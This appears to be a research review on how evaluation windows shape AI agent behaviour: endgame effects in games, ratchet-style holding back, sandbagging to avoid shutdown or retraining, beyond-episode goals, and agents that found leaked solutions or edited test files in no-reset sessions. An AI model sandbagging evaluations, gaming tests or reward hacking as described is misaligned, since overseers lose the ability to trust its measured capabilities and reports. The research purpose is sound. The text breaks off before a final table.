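Partial credit distinguishes agents that pass/fail scoring would rate the same. Across 17 models, only 6.4% of runs passed, and 62.8% made some progress without passing. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the tasks and had a mean score of 0.51. Kimi K2.6 passed none but came close on five, with a top score of 0.94.

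Partial credit can also change which work an agent should do first. Suppose an agent has 90 minutes for a task with four equally weighted subtasks, three that take 20 minutes each and one that takes an hour. It scores 0.75 if it does the short subtasks first and 0.5 if it starts with the long one. A pass-or-fail score would be zero in both cases. On this benchmark, 79% of the runs that fell short were still going when time ran out. But the models had not been trained on these scores and couldn't see most of the checks, so the results don't show whether agents respond to this incentive.

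The benchmark also doesn't reward finishing early. The grader runs once, at the end, and scores only the final state of the files and programs. An agent that reaches 0.6 after 20 minutes and then gets stuck scores the same as one that reaches 0.6 in the last minute. Running the same grader every ten minutes and averaging the results would give them different scores.

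## What do agents do when they know scoring is about to stop?

In the last few steps of a window, an agent can gain from actions that would have been foolish earlier, because most of their consequences arrive after scoring ends. A change in behaviour caused by knowing when scoring will end is called an endgame effect. Pardo and colleagues demonstrated this early on with trained agents. In their simplest task, the Last Moment problem, the best policy is to wait until the final step to jump into a trap, so that the window closes before the penalties begin.

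### Taking risks as time runs out

The time left can also change how much risk is worth taking. In a second task, Queue of Cars, the agent drives in slow traffic, nine places from an exit. It scores 1 if it reaches the exit in time and 0 otherwise. On each step it can stay in the queue, which moves it up one place 50% of the time, or overtake, which moves it up 80% of the time but has a 10% chance of a crash that ends the run.

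With unlimited time, an agent that stays in the queue always reaches the exit, while one that overtakes on every step gets there 35% of the time. With nine steps left, the agent has to move up on every step to reach the exit. Overtaking then succeeds 13% of the time, and queueing succeeds 0.2% of the time.

For cases in between, let A be the agent's chance of success if this step moves it up a place, and B its chance if it stays where it is. Its overall chances are then:

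- Queueing: 0.5A + 0.5B
- Overtaking: 0.8A + 0.1B

So overtaking is better when A is more than a third larger than B. For an agent one place from the exit, this holds only on the last step. For an agent two places away, it holds with two or three steps left but not with four. A crash scores the same as a late arrival, so an agent about to run out of time loses little by risking a crash.

Agents trained with PPO learned to adjust their risk in this way when they received the remaining time as an input. Without that input, they could learn only a fixed mix of queueing and overtaking for each position, and the mix depended on the random seed.

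The hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, earns reward for moving forward and a bonus for staying upright. In episodes of 300 steps, the agent that could see the time learned to hop normally and then throw itself forward just before the limit. The dive gained some extra distance, and the episode ended before a fall could reduce its reward.

The agent without a clock didn't learn to dive, but hiding the time caused other problems. The same position sometimes led to more reward and sometimes to the end of the run, so the agent could learn only their average. With γ at 1, it learned to stand still and collect the bonus for staying upright. Hiding the clock may also fail, since an agent can sometimes infer the time from other clues, such as how far it has travelled.

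### Adding a value at the cut-off

If the real task continues after the episode ends, the better fix is to add terminal value. Pardo and colleagues add an estimate, V, of the discounted reward that the agent would go on to earn from its final state:

score = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿV

The training code has to distinguish between two kinds of ending. If the hopper falls over, it can earn no more reward, so V, the estimate of future reward, is zero. If the time limit interrupts a hopper that is still going, the code adds V. Pardo and colleagues say that treating both endings as final is a common mistake.

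Including a terminal value removes the reason to dive. Suppose a hopper earns 1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99. If it is upright at the cut-off and could hop indefinitely, its future is worth about 100, while a falling hopper's is worth almost nothing. A dive would therefore have to gain about as much reward as a hundred ordinary steps to be worthwhile.

With this change, a hopper trained on episodes of only 200 steps learned to keep hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. The method also worked in a task with no natural end, in which a ball pushes a cube to one target after another. An agent trained on 50-step episodes, usually long enough to reach one target, reached far more targets in 1,000-step tests than an agent trained without the estimate.

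The clock and the terminal value have different effects on a small grid with two goals. One goal gives a reward of 50 and the other 20, each move subtracts 1, and episodes last three steps. An agent with neither correction always heads for the nearer goal, even when it can't get there in time. An agent that sees the time stays put when both goals are out of reach, and its policy is best if the task really ends after three steps. An agent with terminal value instead of a clock heads for the more valuable goal from anywhere on the grid, and its policy is best if the task continues after three steps.

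The estimate can reach beyond the episode because the agent has met positions like those at the cut-off earlier in other episodes, with time left to see what followed. This requires varied starting points and reasonably accurate predictions. The estimate can't account for something that never happens within any episode, such as a joint that wears out after 10,000 steps.

### A known last round

Most of the evidence on language models comes from repeated games, especially the prisoner's dilemma. In a common version, two players who cooperate get 3 points each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Defecting therefore earns more points in any single round, whatever the other player does, so cooperation depends on the prospect of later rewards or retaliation.

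If both players know round ten is the last, neither can retaliate afterwards, so both should defect. Nothing that happens in round nine can then affect round ten, so both should defect in round nine as well. Repeating this argument back to the first round is called backward induction, and it implies that two fully rational players who know each other to be rational will never cooperate.

Against some opponents, other strategies score higher than always defecting. A tit-for-tat player cooperates first and then copies the other player's previous move. Over ten rounds against this player, always defecting earns 14 points, always cooperating earns 30, and cooperating until a final defection earns 32. An agent can therefore have good reason to cooperate for nine rounds and defect in the tenth.

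In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models and told them the current round and the total number of rounds. The endgame analysis covers 7,668 ten-round sequences. This table shows how often some of the models cooperated.

| Model | Sequences | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 100% | 55.6% | 56.9% |
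| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90 | 100% | 58.9% | 58.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87 | 100% | 60.9% | 32.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61 | 86.9% | 54.1% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 | 62.5% | 30.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68 | 89.7% | 47.1% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 378 | 2.4% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Affonso describes three types of agent. Terminal cooperators, such as Opus 4.6, cooperate more than half the time even in the last round. Strategic exploiters, such as Gemini 3 Pro, cooperate more than half the time in round nine but less than 10% of the time in round ten. Unconditional defectors, such as GPT-5 Nano, cooperate less than 20% of the time throughout. People typically cooperate in 10% to 20% of final rounds.

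The types don't cover every model. Sonnet 4.5 had a large endgame effect but still cooperated in about a third of final rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-4.1 had already dropped below 50% cooperation by round nine, then stopped or nearly stopped cooperating in round ten. The difference between Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 suggests that endgame behaviour can change a lot from one version to the next.

The drop in Opus 4.6's cooperation rate from 100% to 57% was probably a response to opponents that defected rather than an endgame effect. It cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent had defected, and its cooperation rate barely changed between rounds nine and ten. Affonso suggests that such models may value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may not apply backward induction to the choice.

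There are other reasons for caution. Every model in the table except GPT-5 Nano played only against fixed programs such as tit-for-tat, once for each combination of game and opponent. The rates also combine ten different games, and in some of them defection isn't the obvious last move. Still, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated 54% of the time in the second-to-last round and never in 61 final rounds, which would be hard to explain by anything other than the approaching end.

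### Gradual declines

When agents know which round is the last, some seem to reduce their cooperation well before it. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), groups of three agents decided whether to contribute to a shared pot over ten rounds, knowing how many rounds there would be. With GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, cooperation started at roughly 40% to 60% and declined, and by the end most agents were keeping their money.

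A gradual decline could also occur because agents stop contributing once one of them does, whether or not the end is near. Repeating the game with a stated length of 20 rounds would help separate the two explanations, since a reaction to the deadline should then come later.

*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) provides more direct evidence that agents count the rounds. Gemini agents played games in which they bid for a resource or chose how much to produce, and their written reasoning included explicit backward induction. In the formula fitted to their behavior, the weight an agent puts on other agents' payoffs is proportional to the share of rounds remaining. If nothing else changes, the weight in a ten-round game falls to half its starting value after five rounds and to zero at the end.

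That formula describes agents that had received a lot of help. One prompt explained why low bids would benefit everyone and told the agent to punish opponents that exploited it. When Yao and colleagues left out the number of rounds, the agents seemed to switch at random between short-term and long-term play, and the results became unstable.

### A model that ignored the last round

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) found no such adjustment in Qwen 2.5, a family of open models. Four agents each received 20 tokens per round and chose how many to put into a shared pot. Each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every agent, so the giver lost 0.6 tokens and the group as a whole gained 0.6.

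Teo compared a game of ten rounds with one that had an 80% chance of continuing after each round. The 32-billion-parameter model contributed 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the end was uncertain. But when the prompt added that this was the final round, the model still contributed its usual amount at all but one temperature (the setting for randomness), an exception Teo treats as noise. Smaller models didn't respond even to whether the end was fixed or uncertain.

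When Teo told the 32B model how much the others would give, it raised its own contribution by about half a token or more for each extra token of theirs. It also gave more when the ending was uncertain, even though that game would last only five rounds on average. Teo concludes that the model associates an open-ended game with cooperation but doesn't work out how much to give in a particular round.

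### When the end is uncertain

If agents don't know which round will be the last, they can't reason backwards from it. Suppose the prisoner's dilemma continues after each round with probability q, and the other player cooperates until the first defection, then never again. Cooperating throughout is worth 3/(1−q), while defecting from now on is worth 5 + q/(1−q). Cooperation is worth more if q is above 0.5.

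In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) ran tournaments with these payoffs and told the models the chance that each round would be the last. The table shows how often two of the models cooperated.

| Chance of stopping | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini's near-total defection at 75% fits the calculation, since q is then only 0.25, but GPT-4o mini's behavior doesn't, since it cooperated most when there was least reason to. However, Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and successful players multiplied while the others died out. In the 75% tournament, GPT-4o mini had disappeared by the third of five phases. By the fourth, Gemini was playing only against copies of itself and a strategy that opens by defecting, which would have lowered its cooperation rate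 further.

Zheng, Zhou and Wang (2025), in *Beyond Nash Equilibrium*, used the design of a 2005 experiment on people to compare games with fixed and uncertain endings but the same average length. The table gives the percentage of cooperative choices, averaged across six models.

| Average rounds | People, fixed end | People, uncertain end | Models, fixed end | Models, uncertain end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
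| 1 | 10% | 9% | 16% | 33% |
| 2 | 10% | 27% | 21% | 38% |
| 4 | 21% | 38% | 24% | 38% |

People cooperated more as the chance of the game continuing rose from 0% to 50% and then 75%. The models cooperated more when the end was uncertain, but the chance of continuing made little difference. The 0% result is especially odd, because a game with no chance of continuing is the same as a one-round game. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the models reacted to wording about the future instead of the incentive.

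The average depends heavily on two models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in 37.5% of the one-round games and in every game with a zero chance of continuing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rates were 25% and 62.5%. The other four models together cooperated about 9% of the time in both conditions. Each model made only about 32 choices in the one-round condition, so even the larger differences are somewhat uncertain.

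In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* by Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), the agents saw the current round number but didn't know that the game would stop after 15 rounds. They cooperated in 89% to 95% of valid moves through the end. This is consistent with late defection depending on knowing when the game will end, but the agents could also exchange promises, which may have helped them cooperate.

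### Why the studies disagree

Teo attributes the conflict with Affonso's results to model size. The frontier models that defected in the last round are probably much larger than 32 billion parameters, and backward induction may appear only in models that large. This could explain Qwen's behavior, but not that of Opus 4.6, which kept cooperating despite being far more capable than Qwen. An agent may be able to recognize that defecting would raise its score and still choose to cooperate.

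The studies also differed in how much the models could reason before choosing. Teo's prompt asked for only a number, while Affonso's models could write out their thoughts first. A model that has to answer immediately has little opportunity to notice that nobody can retaliate. The games differed too. Most of Affonso's frontier models faced fixed programs, while Teo's agents played in groups of four. Nobody appears to have tested the same model in the same game with and without written reasoning, while also varying whether it knows when the game will end.

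Some apparent endgame effects could come from software errors. Pechon-Elkins and Chun corrected their first release because a 1,024-token limit had made some models return empty answers, which the software silently replaced with fixed moves. If a model reasons for longer as the history of a game grows, such failures would become more common in later rounds. They are unlikely to explain Gemini's sudden change, because Affonso excluded unreadable answers, which made up less than 1% of the total.

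These studies measure what language models do when told the rules of a game and, in most cases, how it will end, without training them on that game. A model might defect in round ten because it has read about the prisoner's dilemma, because earlier training rewarded similar choices, or because it worked out the answer on the spot. The hopper, by contrast, learned to dive by being trained on its score. Fable 5's plan to cut spending in the last weeks of CEO-Bench is closer to ordinary work than these games are, but that model was also told about its score rather than trained on it.

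### People facing deadlines

People whose pay depends on a closing date also change their behaviour around it. Paul Oyer (1998), in *Fiscal Year Ends and Nonlinear Incentive Contracts*, studied the sales of American manufacturing firms. Firms end their financial years in different months, so Oyer could separate the effect of the deadline from seasonal patterns such as Christmas shopping. Sales tended to be higher at the end of a firm's financial year and lower at the start of the next.

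Oyer attributes the pattern to the bonuses that salespeople and executives often earn for reaching an annual target. Someone just short of the target in December has a strong reason to work harder, offer a discount, or persuade a customer to order a few weeks early, while someone who has already passed it may prefer to save an order for January. The dip at the start of the year suggests that at least part of the surge consists of sales that would otherwise have come in the next year, which improves the current year's figures without adding much to the two-year total.

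In *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, Pascal Courty and Gerald Marschke (2004) found a similar response in public agencies that ran a federal job-training programme in the United States. The agencies received awards based partly on how many trainees had jobs when they officially left. An agency had some choice over that date, so it could record a trainee who found work quickly as having left at once, and keep an unemployed trainee enrolled in the hope that they would find a job.

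The awards also depended on annual targets. An agency safely above its target could record its weakest results before the programme year closed, without reducing its award, and start the next year with a better group of trainees. An agency with no hope of reaching its target had the same incentive. Courty and Marschke found that agencies did time their reports to increase their awards, and that this gaming made the training less effective.

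## Do agents hold back until the window has closed?

An AI agent could hold back work, like the salesperson who saves an order for January, and it could have three reasons. Its score may be the same whenever it does the work, so it would lose nothing by waiting. High output now may lead to harder targets later. Or a high score may threaten something the agent wants after the evaluation window closes, for instance because its developers would respond by retraining it.

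Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability during an evaluation, for example to avoid harder targets or retraining. It differs from mere delay, since an agent that delays can still finish with a full score.

### Delay that costs nothing

Under terminal scoring, an agent with 100 steps for a ten-step job can start on step 1 or step 91 and score the same. The rule favours neither, so when a trained agent starts depends on other pressures, such as the risk of running out of time. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a training method in which a language model can have several attempts at a question and earns the same +1 for a correct answer on any of them. But the number of attempts varies at random, and when the model gets only one, it has to answer correctly on that attempt to earn the +1.

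In practice, a score that ignores timing can teach a model to settle on its first answer rather than delay. The model in *PAG* (2025) answers a question, checks its answer, and revises it if it finds a mistake. When trainers rewarded only the final output, the model learned to approve every first answer and stopped revising, so its accuracy depended entirely on the first attempt.

*Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) reports that training a model for accuracy alone made it increasingly likely to abandon a correct answer and then return to it. A score based only on the final answer doesn't penalise this.

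### Low output that keeps targets low

Economists call the second reason for holding back the ratchet effect. Weitzman (1980), in *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives*, writes that economic planners almost universally use current performance to help set future targets. A firm therefore has to weigh higher rewards now against harder targets later.

Suppose an agent works for three periods and can produce 6 to 10 units in each. Its pay is its output minus a target. The first target is 6, and each later target is the previous period's output. If the outputs are y₁, y₂ and y₃, then

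total pay = (y₁ − 6) + (y₂ − y₁) + (y₃ − y₂) = y₃ − 6

Output in the first two periods cancels out, but the effort still has a cost. At 0.1 per unit, the results are:

| Plan | Outputs | Targets | Total pay | Effort cost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full effort | 10, 10, 10 | 6, 10, 10 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Hold back until the last period | 6, 6, 10 | 6, 6, 6 | 4 | 2.2 | 1.8 |

The agent does better by holding back, and the operator gets 22 units instead of 30. If the target stayed at 6, full effort would net 9 and holding back would still net 1.8.

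The incentive also depends on how far ahead the agent looks. If it cares only about the current period, an extra unit brings a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.1, so it works at full capacity. With a discount factor γ per period, an extra unit in either of the first two periods earns 1 now but loses γ in the next period, a gain of 1−γ before the penalty. Holding back is best only if γ is above 0.9, so discounting the future more steeply can make the agent work harder.

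The target also has to respond strongly to output. If it moves only halfway towards the latest output, an extra unit in period 1 adds 1 to pay immediately, then subtracts 0.5 in period 2 and 0.25 in period 3. That leaves a gain of 0.25, which is more than the effort cost, so full effort is best again.

In this example, the agent knows in advance how targets will be set. *Planning Under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole, 1983) studies a planner who can't commit to a rule and doesn't know how productive a firm is. The planner has to pay enough to keep an unproductive firm operating, which gives a productive firm a surplus. If the productive firm reveals its ability, the planner can cut its pay until the surplus disappears. The productive firm may therefore produce as little as an unproductive one would. To get productive firms to reveal their ability,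 the planner may have to pay more per unit in the first period than would be best for that period alone.

### Tests with workers

People do hold back in this way. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, paid participants 20 cents for each fundraising letter they put in an envelope, over two ten-minute periods. Participants whose rate was fixed completed 34.6 letters on average in the first period. Another group, who knew that anyone completing more than 29 would get only 10 cents per letter in the second period, averaged 29.4.

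Workers had a large incentive to hold back. A worker who could complete 34.6 letters in the first period and 44.7 in the second, the averages at the fixed rate, would earn about $11.39 by working at full speed throughout and $14.74 by stopping at 29 in the first period. Under the threat of a cut, 71% of workers completed 29 or fewer, compared with 24% at the fixed rate. Stronger evidence of holding back is that 36% completed exactly 28 or 29, compared with 2% at the fixed rate.

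Judging workers as a group removed most of the effect. The rate fell for all seven members only if at least four of them completed more than 29, so each worker could hope that others would hold back. Average output was 33.5, not significantly below that of the fixed-rate group. But when the seven could talk for three minutes beforehand, 53% completed 29 or fewer.

Bellemare and Shearer (2014), in *Measuring Ratchet Effects within a Firm*, ran a field experiment at a tree-planting company whose workers did not know they were being studied. The manager started them on a new block of land at the usual 16 cents per tree. He promised to raise the rate if they planted fewer trees in the first few days than they had on an earlier block with the same conditions.

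After adjusting for the weather, Bellemare and Shearer found that output fell by 19% overall, with a drop of 15% on a block where the work would last about five days and 40% on one where it would last ten. The difference fits the theory, since a higher rate is worth more to workers who will receive it for longer. Once the rate rose to 20 cents, output returned to roughly its earlier level. However, the experiment involved only two small crews, and without the weather adjustment, the drop on the shorter block was 6% and not statistically significant.

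Experiments like these are useful because the ratchet effect is hard to measure from company records. Matějka, Mahlendorf and Schäffer (2024) show that tests used in earlier research can detect the effect where none exists.

### Goals that extend past the window

An agent facing a ratchet works at full capacity in the last period, because there is no later target to raise. An agent that cares about what happens after the window closes may hold back even then. Carlsmith calls goals that extend past the incentivized episode "beyond-episode goals". One example is an imagined model that wants as many gold coins as possible over all time.

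Dyer, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2025), in *Sandbagging in a Simple Survival Bandit Problem*, work out when such an agent should sandbag. In their model, an agent takes a 50-step test of dangerous abilities, and a more dangerous answer earns a higher score and more reward. If its total reaches a threshold, the evaluators shut it down and it loses everything it has earned. Otherwise they release it to act freely for a further period. Its most dangerous action is worth 78.4 points per step on average.

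The evaluators' window is 50 steps, but the agent maximises reward over a much longer one. With a threshold of 200, it can keep less than 200 points from the test, while 100 free steps afterwards are worth about 7,840, so the best policy is mostly to choose the least dangerous action, which averages 2.4 points. With a threshold of 1,000, the agent can use its most dangerous action for roughly the first 5 to 10 steps before holding back. Dyer and colleagues calculated this policy directly, so the result shows what would be optimal for an agent with these aims, not that training produces such an agent.

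Longer training episodes would not directly reward a model for having beyond-episode goals, meaning goals that concern what happens after the episode ends. Training with month-long episodes can penalise a model for ignoring consequences up to a month away, but not for ignoring the far future. A model that gives up reward within the month for the sake of the far future scores worse. Carlsmith notes that this basic argument against beyond-episode goals applies equally to five-minute and year-long episodes.

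Even so, Carlsmith thinks that longer episodes make such goals somewhat more likely. A model trained on them gets more practice at reasoning about distant consequences and so predicts them better. It may also think more about events after the episode, which its goals could then attach to. Training would then have to change less to make the model plan for the distant future. Carlsmith also suspects that a model trained to care about a whole year is more likely to drop the time limit altogether, but calls this intuition hazy and doesn't know how to justify it. It might hold if shorter limits were simpler to learn, but "five minutes" isn't obviously a simpler idea than "a month".

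Developers could also deliberately train models to have goals that extend beyond the episode. Nobody can train a model on thousands of year-long attempts to run a company, so they might use short episodes and reward actions that seem likely to raise next year's profit. The model might then learn to care about next year's profit, or only about impressing its assessors. Carlsmith adds that assessors who rely on predictions may be unable to distinguish between some long-term goals, such as making a profit honestly and making it at the public's expense. But if the assessors are accurate and hard to manipulate, a model that pursues the intended goal would score as well as one that games the assessment.

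An agent in a long episode can also have reason to hide its intentions even if it has no goals beyond the episode. Carlsmith points out that a model that wants only reward within the episode would still benefit from helping to seize control of the reward process, if the effort succeeded before the episode ended.

### Evidence from AI training

Some AI training has used a reward with the same form as the ratchet. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a method, called SCoRe, in which a model answers a question twice. The second attempt earns a bonus of

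α × (second score − first score)

so the first answer acts as the target for the second. Abbasloo and Cheng reran SCoRe with α set to 10 and one point for each correct answer. Two correct answers then score 2 in total, while a wrong answer followed by a correct one scores 11. The highest-scoring policy is to get the first answer wrong on purpose.

The models did not obviously learn to hold back on their first answers. The average accuracy of first answers rose from 53.3% to 55.3% for Qwen3-8B and from 27.0% to 32.9% for Gemma-2 9B. Other training methods brought Gemma's first answers to about 37%, so the bonus may have held them back a little. But SCoRe's results for Gemma varied a lot between training runs, and its first stage is designed to keep first answers close to the original model's, which could explain the gap. Training was also short, at 100 steps for Gemma and 250 for Qwen, so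 the models may not have had time to learn to hold back.

Abbasloo and Cheng also developed their own method, in which a model answers, argues against its answer, and then gives a final one. They mention seeing the first answer get worse so that there was something to correct, but give no figures and don't describe the conditions. The models in their main results did not do this. Giving a worse first answer has no advantage under the reward those models received. A model that recovers from a wrong first answer earns at most 2.4, the same as a model that is right throughout and judges the counterargument correctly.

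That brief remark is the closest example of holding back under an ordinary reward. No published experiment appears to show that an ordinary windowed score causes sustained sandbagging in a model that nobody had trained or told to underperform. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) shows that language models can strategically underperform during training and so limit what they learn from it, but it doesn't show that ordinary training makes them do this.

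### Telling sandbagging from inability

An evaluator can't tell from a low score alone whether an agent is sandbagging or lacks the ability. To establish sandbagging, the evaluator needs evidence that the agent could have done better and deliberately held back.

A small amount of extra training can reveal hidden ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute and its partners tested this in a contest between two teams. One team prepared five models, some of which it had trained to sandbag, or deliberately underperform, and the other tried to identify them. Training on a single correct example from the test restored the full performance of every sandbagging model. But it sometimes improved the other models too, so a jump in performance didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. The second team classified only one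 of the five models correctly before it could use training, and two once it could.

Clinical psychologists look for scores that are worse than chance. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a set of two-option questions should get about half right, so a much lower score suggests that they recognise the right answers and avoid them. Cacioli (2026) tried this in *Below-Chance Blindness*, telling three small language models to underperform on ten-option questions. None scored significantly below chance (10%) in any of four subjects.

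Two of the models largely ignored the instruction. The third, Llama-3-8B, chose options E and F 58% of the time, regardless of which answer was correct. On physics questions where the answer was E, its accuracy rose by 33 percentage points. When Cacioli instead told the models to pick the least likely answer, the two that had ignored the first instruction scored as low as 2.4% and 3%. A score far below chance is therefore good evidence that a model can identify the correct answer, but a model that scores above chance may still be sandbagging.

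The order of the scores may also help detect sandbagging. Dyer and colleagues propose a statistical test for whether a sequence of scores fits a sandbagging agent better than an incapable one. In simulations with a threshold of 500, the test distinguished the two almost perfectly. With a threshold of 100 and 100 free steps after the test, it was almost useless, because the best way to sandbag was to behave almost exactly like an incapable agent. The method also assumes that the evaluator can calculate how a sandbagging agent would behave.

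The most direct evidence would come from changing only the consequences of a high score, as Cardella and Depew did with the envelopes. An incapable agent should do equally badly whether or not a high score leads to harder targets or retraining, while a sandbagging agent's scores might cluster just below the threshold. Fixing later targets in advance would test specifically for a ratchet. Beyond-episode goals are harder to test for because the agent has to believe that the consequences have changed. If it doubts the evaluators' promise not to retrain it, it may hold back in both conditions and look incapable.

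## What happens when each task is scored on its own but the work carries over?

An agent can make later work harder without deliberately holding anything back. Suppose it has six tasks for the same customer and could spend extra time on the first writing a script that would help with the other five. If trainers score each task separately and reset the computer in between, the extra time earns no reward. If they also give downstream credit, which is reward for an action's effect on later tasks, the script can be worth writing. Developers usually train and test agents with resets, but deployed agents often keep their files, memory and conversation history from one task to the next.

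### The same tasks with and without resets

*No Reset* (Froger, Bettini and colleagues, 2026) ran three models on the same tasks in two ways. In independent runs, each task began in a fresh session. In sequential runs, the agent worked through up to 40 tasks in one session. The grading was also the same, so each sequential result can be compared with an independent one.

The tasks came from two existing benchmarks. In GAIA2, the agent is a personal assistant with simulated email, messaging, calendar and contacts apps. Each session had 4 to 20 tasks, and everything carried over from one task to the next, including the agent's mistakes. In SWE-Bench Pro, the agent fixes reported problems in real software projects. Its conversation and its own files carried over, but the testers restored the project's code to the correct version before each task. A bad fix could still mislead the agent later,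 but it couldn't break the code for the next task.

The table shows the percentage of runs that succeeded, with the independent result first and the sequential result second.

| Model | GAIA2 Search | GAIA2 Execution | SWE-Bench Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 87.6 → 86.2 | 83.2 → 80.2 | 51.0 → 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 90.2 → 92.1 | 70.9 → 68.2 | 53.8 → 53.6 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 81.3 → 76.0 | 70.1 → 63.8 | 50.4 → 44.3 |

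DeepSeek v4 Pro lost five or six points on every set of tasks, while the other two models changed much less. But a model can become less reliable even when its average stays steady. GPT-5.4's average on SWE-Bench Pro hardly moved, yet the share of problems it solved on all three attempts fell from 44.5% to 36.9%.

### Less work on each task

All three models did less work per task in the sequential runs. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 wrote 20% fewer output tokens, Opus 4.6 wrote 46% fewer and DeepSeek wrote 60% fewer. On GAIA2 the reduction began by the second task, long before the session's history was close to filling the context window (the amount of text the model can take in at once). The sequential runs weren't necessarily cheaper, though, because the model has to process a longer history at every step.

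Some of the reduction in effort was sensible. On SWE-Bench Pro, the models looked at 24% to 32% fewer files. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 relied on what they had learned about a project from earlier tasks and lost almost no accuracy. DeepSeek cut its effort further and did worse. It made broad edits early on and changed existing test files 542 times, compared with 56 in the independent runs.

On GAIA2, the models often saved Python scripts and reused them unprompted. One script fetched contacts ten at a time and stopped at 130. Such a script can earn full marks on a task that needs only the first 130 contacts, then return an incomplete list in a later task. Among 1,574 sequential runs that used scripts to page through records, those with a fixed limit succeeded 77.2% of the time, compared with 86.7% for those that checked they had retrieved everything. Froger and colleagues did not adjust this comparison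 for the model or the task, so the limit may not account for the whole difference.

Cheating can also carry over from one task to the next. In a pilot run, a configuration error left the correct solutions in the project's hidden history. The sequential agents found them during the early tasks and had a 100% success rate by the third task. The agents in independent runs never did this, because each reset erased what they had discovered. So an agent can learn a form of reward hacking within a session, without further training.

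The models did worse when their context window was enlarged from 200,000 tokens to a million, which let nearly the whole SWE-Bench Pro session fit without being summarised. Compared with independent runs, success fell by 4.3 points for GPT-5.4, 7.1 for Opus 4.6 and 15.1 for DeepSeek, and all three models did even less work. Information lost in summaries therefore can't be the main cause of the decline.

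### Training on a sequence of tasks

Froger and colleagues also developed a training method called Seq-RL. The model starts with about 100,000 tokens of history from earlier tasks, only about a quarter of which succeeded. It then does six more tasks without a reset, and the trainers repeat this eight times from the same starting point. If rᵢ is the score on task i, the reward for the work done on that task is

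Rᵢ = 0.85 × rᵢ + 0.15 × (mean of rᵢ₊₁, …, r₆)

No tasks follow the last one, so its reward is just its own score. Each score depends mostly on whether the task succeeded, with a little credit for getting some of the required changes right.

For work on the first task, this formula gives each of the other five tasks a weight of only 0.03. Suppose that writing a reusable script lowers the first task's expected score by 0.05. That reduces the reward by 0.0425, so the script has to raise the average score on the other five tasks by about 0.28 to make up for the loss. If all six tasks counted equally, a rise of 0.01 on each of the other five would be enough.

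The researchers trained Muse Glimmer-30B on assistant tasks like those in GAIA2, then tested it on SWE-Bench Pro, although the training had included no software tasks. To find out which part of the method mattered, they also trained versions without the long history, the six-task sequences, or both.

| Training | Independent | Sequential | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 45.8% | 25.6% | −20.2 |
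| Single tasks | 46.3% | 24.4% | −21.9 |
| Single tasks after a long history | 47.6% | 41.3% | −6.3 |
| Six tasks from a fresh start | 47.6% | 36.9% | −10.7 |
| Six tasks after a long history (Seq-RL) | 48.0% | 42.0% | −6.0 |

Ordinary single-task training left a gap of 21.9 points, and Seq-RL reduced it to 6.0. But most of the improvement came from practice with long histories. A model trained on one task at a time after a long history, with no credit for later tasks, reached 41.3% in sequential runs. Seq-RL scored only 0.7 points higher, and 0.4 and 1.2 points higher on the two parts of GAIA2. Training on sequences improved efficiency more clearly, since Seq-RL used 41% fewer output tokens on SWE-Bench Pro than the single-task model trained with long histories.

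Downstream credit seems to have helped only a little, if at all. When Froger and colleagues removed it and kept everything else the same, sequential success fell from 42.0% to 39.1% on SWE-Bench Pro, from 92.5% to 90.1% on GAIA2 Search, and from 86.3% to 84.6% on GAIA2 Execution. The confidence intervals overlap in all three cases, and Froger and colleagues call this limited evidence. After a long history, training on sequences without downstream credit also did slightly worse than training on single tasks, which is another reason to be cautious about differences of two or three points.

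Downstream credit may matter more when early tasks reveal something that later ones need. In *Connect the Dots*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a game in which the player crosses a frozen lake using four buttons. The buttons' directions are scrambled in each new environment but stay the same for every task within it. Between tasks, the model writes a note to use in later ones. The reward for each stage is the mean score of the current task and all later ones, so a later task counts as much as the current one. The note earns only a small reward for its format, so nearly all its credit comes from later tasks.

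After training, the model's success rate rose from about 18% to 45% on a task without notes, and from 28% to 76% on the fourth task in a sequence. The larger gain on the fourth task suggests that the model learned to pass on useful information. These figures reflect the whole training method, though, so they don't isolate the effect of downstream credit.

### Did resets in training cause the fall in effort?

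*No Reset* doesn't establish whether agents do less work in long sessions because their developers trained them with resets. The study did not control how the three frontier models were trained, and the results for Muse Glimmer-30B don't fit a simple version of that explanation. The table shows that model's average output per task on SWE-Bench Pro.
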